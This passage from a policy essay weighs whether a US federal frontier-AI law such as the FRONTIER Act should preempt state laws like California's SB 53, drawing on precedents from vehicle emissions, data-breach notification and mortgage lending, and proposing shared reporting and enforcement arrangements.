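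Trahan's November revision would turn the clause into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. But it is hard to decide whether a state law is more protective when it is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but its whistleblower protection is stronger, because the July bill has no clause against firing whistleblowers. A court that compared whole laws would have to choose one and lose the stronger provision in the other. The final text should require courts to compare each duty separately, so that California would keep its whistleblower rules and lose its deadline. It should leave the comparison to courts because a commerce secretary who disliked state regulation could declare every state law weaker.

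Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that after safety advocates criticized the draft in October, the company said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The cost of many rulebooks

The industry's main argument is that a company selling one product across the country should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate is weak evidence of what frontier safety laws cost, since only three states have them and they fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that reports quickly can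 meet both California's and New York's deadlines.

Experience with cars suggests that an industry can operate under more than one standard. California began regulating exhaust fumes in the 1960s. In 1967 Congress barred the other states from setting their own standards for new cars, but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face two sets of standards at most. Federal rules have often followed California's. The political scientist David Vogel named this pull toward stricter standards the "California effect".

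The arrangement's weakness is that California needs federal permission to set stricter rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of its permissions, including the one for its plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars, and California sued. A federal law that set only minimum standards would be safer for the states, because they could adopt stricter rules without applying for permission each time.

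Differing state rules do more harm when they lead to incompatible orders. If California ordered OpenAI to halt a training run in San Francisco, the order would stop that work for customers everywhere. Another state might want the model kept running because its hospitals relied on it. So the case for a single federal decision maker is much stronger for emergency stops than for audits or published frameworks.

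### States as testing grounds and as insurance

Data-breach law is a good example of a state experiment that spread. Since 2003 California has required companies to tell residents when someone steals their personal data. When the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach in 2005, it at first notified only Californians, about 35,000 of them. After officials in other states protested, it notified roughly 110,000 people elsewhere. By 2018 every state had a breach law. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that such laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average.

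That benefit is modest, and state laws can spread without leading to a national one. Congress never passed a general breach law, so companies still have to deal with dozens of different definitions and deadlines. State laws can also be poor experiments if the public can't see the results. Companies notify the victims of a breach, but SB 53's incident reports go to a state office that keeps them confidential.

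OpenAI now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis of a federal standard, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. In August 2026 it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could compromise other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Because the approach depends on compatible laws, a company could endorse it but support state laws only as long as they all stayed close to the version it preferred.

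One argument for state authority is that it provides insurance, because states can act if a federal regulator stops doing its job. Mortgage lending offers some evidence. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis* (2012), by Lei Ding and colleagues, found that in states with strong laws, some kinds of mortgage from these banks became more likely to default relative to mortgages from lenders that state law still covered. Preemption removed a protection when federal supervisors were not providing a good substitute, though it did not cause the financial crisis. In September, a coalition letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

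### Can a few states regulate a national industry?

States probably have the legal authority to regulate frontier AI. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. California's position on AI is stronger, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

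That also gives California a conflict of interest. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. A governor who fears losing those companies may regulate them less strictly, and industry objections contributed to Newsom's 2024 veto. Bonta's lawsuit shows the state will sometimes act anyway.

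States also lack things that a federal regulator could have, such as classified intelligence about foreign hackers and control over chip exports. And people in Ohio can't vote out a California official whose decision affects them. These are good reasons to have a federal law, but they don't show that it has to bar states from setting stricter rules.

### Sharing the work

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, so that a company following the federal standard need not report to the state as well. Congress could build on this with a single reporting form. A developer would file once with the federal regulator, which would have to forward the report to participating states within a day. States with stricter rules could add questions to the form.

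The FRONTIER Act would instead let state attorneys general who opt in enforce federal duties and receive developers' compliance audits. If an audit showed that a company had ignored its own limits on who could copy a model's weights, Illinois could sue even if the US attorney general did nothing.

Companies would then have one set of duties, but many states could sue them. Ten states could each sue over the same late report and ask for different remedies. Congress could prevent this by requiring states to notify one another, combining the cases in one court and counting each violation once. States already pool their work in large cases, which would help those without AI specialists. At least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT before California filed its case.

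Enforcing federal duties would not help if those duties were too weak or the danger too urgent for a lawsuit over fines. Congress could address weak duties by making them a floor that states may exceed. For emergencies, it could let a state with evidence of imminent danger ask the commerce secretary for an order. If the secretary refused or did not answer within 48 hours, the state could take its evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model nationwide for a few days.
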